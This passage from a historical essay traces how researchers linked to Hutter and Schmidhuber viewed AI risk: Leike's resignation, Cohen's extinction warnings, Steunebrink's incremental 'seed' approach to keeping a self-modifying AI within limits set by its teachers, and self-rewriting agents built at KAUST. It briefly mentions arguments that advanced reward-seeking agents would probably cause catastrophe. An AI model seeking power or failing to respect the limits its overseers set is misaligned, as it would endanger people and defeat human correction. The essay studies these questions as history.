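Hutter's students took the subject to some of the leading AI companies. Jan Leike finished his doctorate at ANU in 2016, worked briefly at Oxford and then joined DeepMind. He moved to OpenAI in 2021, where he and Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, later led the team for aligning superintelligence. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put attractive products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He then joined Anthropic.

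Leike's beliefs fairly clearly affected his conduct, since he left a senior job and publicly criticised his employer. His career also shows how little one believer can do if the company has other priorities. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 90 per cent. That range is wider in percentage points than the 5 to 50 per cent Legg gave Kruel, though Legg was talking about extinction within a year of human-level AI.

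Michael Cohen, who worked with Hutter at ANU and then took a doctorate at Oxford, has been more definite, putting the risk at more than 35 per cent in the title of an essay. In January 2023 he told a committee of the British parliament that superhuman AI could kill everyone. He stayed in academic research and later moved to Berkeley, so he had no commercial reason to play down the danger, though like all researchers he had a professional reason to think his own theorems important.

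Tom Everitt wrote his doctoral thesis at ANU on safe AGI and joined DeepMind. In 2018, he, Gary Lea and Hutter argued for precaution without relying on a particular estimate. They considered it a distinct possibility that people would build AGI within a few decades and that it would quickly surpass human intelligence, and they thought this was enough to justify work on AGI safety. They compared that work to a city making its buildings resistant to earthquakes even though an earthquake is fairly unlikely.

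The three careers suggest that studying universal AI with Hutter was associated with taking the risk seriously, but they don't show that the mathematics persuaded anybody. Students who were already worried about superintelligence had an obvious reason to choose one of the few professors with a theory of it, and those who weren't worried are less likely to appear in a history of AI safety.

### Hutter at DeepMind

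Legg recruited Hutter to DeepMind in 2019, a year after the grant. Everitt was already there, as was Laurent Orseau, who had helped invent the delusion box. Hutter kept his connection with ANU. DeepMind offered him former colleagues, large computers and a chance to help build AGI, which he has described as his reward function. These explain the move at least as well as concern about safety does.

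The move put much of the research on dangerous universal agents inside a company that was trying to build powerful agents. This gives the researchers a better chance of influencing what the company builds, but it could also make it awkward for them to publish alarming conclusions. After Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that advanced reward-seeking agents would probably be catastrophic, Google told the news site Motherboard that Hutter had done this work for ANU, not DeepMind, and that the DeepMind affiliation printed in the journal was an error. That may well have been true, but it officially separated Hutter's employer from the most alarming paper he had co-written.

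### Safety research at IDSIA

Although Schmidhuber told Kruel that attempts to ensure that all AIs were provably friendly seemed doomed, his institute, IDSIA, had a safety project within a few years. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher at IDSIA, for a $196,650 grant. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*, he wanted to ensure that machines "robustly remain benevolent" as their abilities came to surpass those of humans.

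Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, describes Steunebrink's objections to relying on proofs. One is that a proof is only as good as its assumptions, and nobody can describe the real world completely. Another is that changes with provable benefits are extremely hard to find, which is also the main practical difficulty with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

A third objection comes from Löb's theorem in logic. Suppose a machine is designing a successor that will act on whatever the successor can prove. To approve the design, the machine must show that everything the successor proves is true. But a consistent system of logic can't show this in general about a system as strong as itself. The machine can therefore approve only a successor with weaker logic, which can approve only a still weaker one. Over many generations, the machines would lose the ability to reason about their successors.

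Steunebrink proposed to let machines grow up instead. A machine would start from a small "seed" of code and make many tiny, reversible changes to itself. It would keep those that worked well over time and discard the others. Teachers would put it under pressure to see whether it still respected the limits they had set, and would go back a step if it didn't. He wanted its values to become constraints on the plans it considered, so that it would protect those values as it became more capable.

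Steunebrink's method resembles Hutter's 2015 suggestion of raising an AI like a child, and it has the same weakness once the machine becomes more capable than its teachers. But it would at least give people many chances to catch problems while the machine was still weak. It also anticipated the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses tests instead of proofs.

Schmidhuber's beliefs don't easily explain the project. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, paid for the grants programme, and Steunebrink was much more worried than Schmidhuber, his director. Steunebrink called the task daunting, but less daunting than "the consequences of getting AI safety wrong". At Schmidhuber's institute, a colleague could evidently disagree with him about safety and criticise proof-based methods like his. The grant was also tiny by industry standards. Steunebrink's and Hutter's grants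 together came to $472,650, less than a thousandth of what Google had paid for DeepMind.

### NNAISENSE and KAUST

Schmidhuber, Steunebrink and three colleagues founded NNAISENSE in 2014. Its long-term aim was general-purpose AI, but it earned money from industrial customers, for example by helping manufacturers control complicated processes. At least one founder, Steunebrink, had worked on safety. However, NNAISENSE is not known for a safety programme like DeepMind's, and the need for one was less obvious at a small company selling software for factories.

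In 2021 KAUST appointed Schmidhuber to lead its AI initiative. The university is young and exceptionally rich, so money and research freedom are enough to explain why he went. His group there helped develop the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, and published the program for anyone to use. The group is better known for making such systems more capable than for studying how to control them.

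This openness fits Schmidhuber's belief that somebody will eventually publish the recipe for self-improving AI, and his hope that everyone will own cheap, powerful machines. But academic computer scientists commonly publish their code whatever they think about extinction, because it helps others check their work and brings them credit. Schmidhuber's beliefs probably mattered mostly because they gave him no reason to withhold code. A director who shared Legg's worries might have hesitated before releasing a program that improves itself, although the current version changes only the software around a language model.

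The lack of a large safety programme is similarly weak evidence about the effect of his views. Most university departments and small AI companies had no such programme either, including many whose leaders had never thought about machines succeeding humans.

### Theorists who reject the risk

Some people who worked with the same mathematics thought the danger unlikely. Eray Özkural, a Turkish computer scientist who has tried to build practical programs based on Solomonoff's theory of induction, disputed the usual argument in his 2014 paper *Godseed*. He thought harmless-looking goals were unlikely to give a machine dangerous drives to seek power and resources. In 2010, Ben Goertzel, who had employed Legg before Legg went to IDSIA, agreed that AGI could be dangerous but argued that Yudkowsky's institute had never shown that an AGI without a proof of safety would almost certainly destroy humanity.

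Özkural and Goertzel show that someone can understand the theory without coming to fear AI. Both wanted to build AGI, which gave them a reason to reject arguments for stopping. Legg wanted to build it too, but he accepted much of the argument and still went ahead.

Özkural's paper is less dismissive than its starting point suggests. He examined broad goals that someone might give a powerful machine, such as preserving life and culture, maximising intelligence or maximising the number of free minds, and found that some that seemed benevolent could be quite dangerous. He therefore suggested limiting the machine's autonomy, giving it social instincts such as attachment to others, and adding a "prime directive" to rule out malicious behaviour. A developer who followed this advice would take many of the precautions that people worried about extinction recommend.
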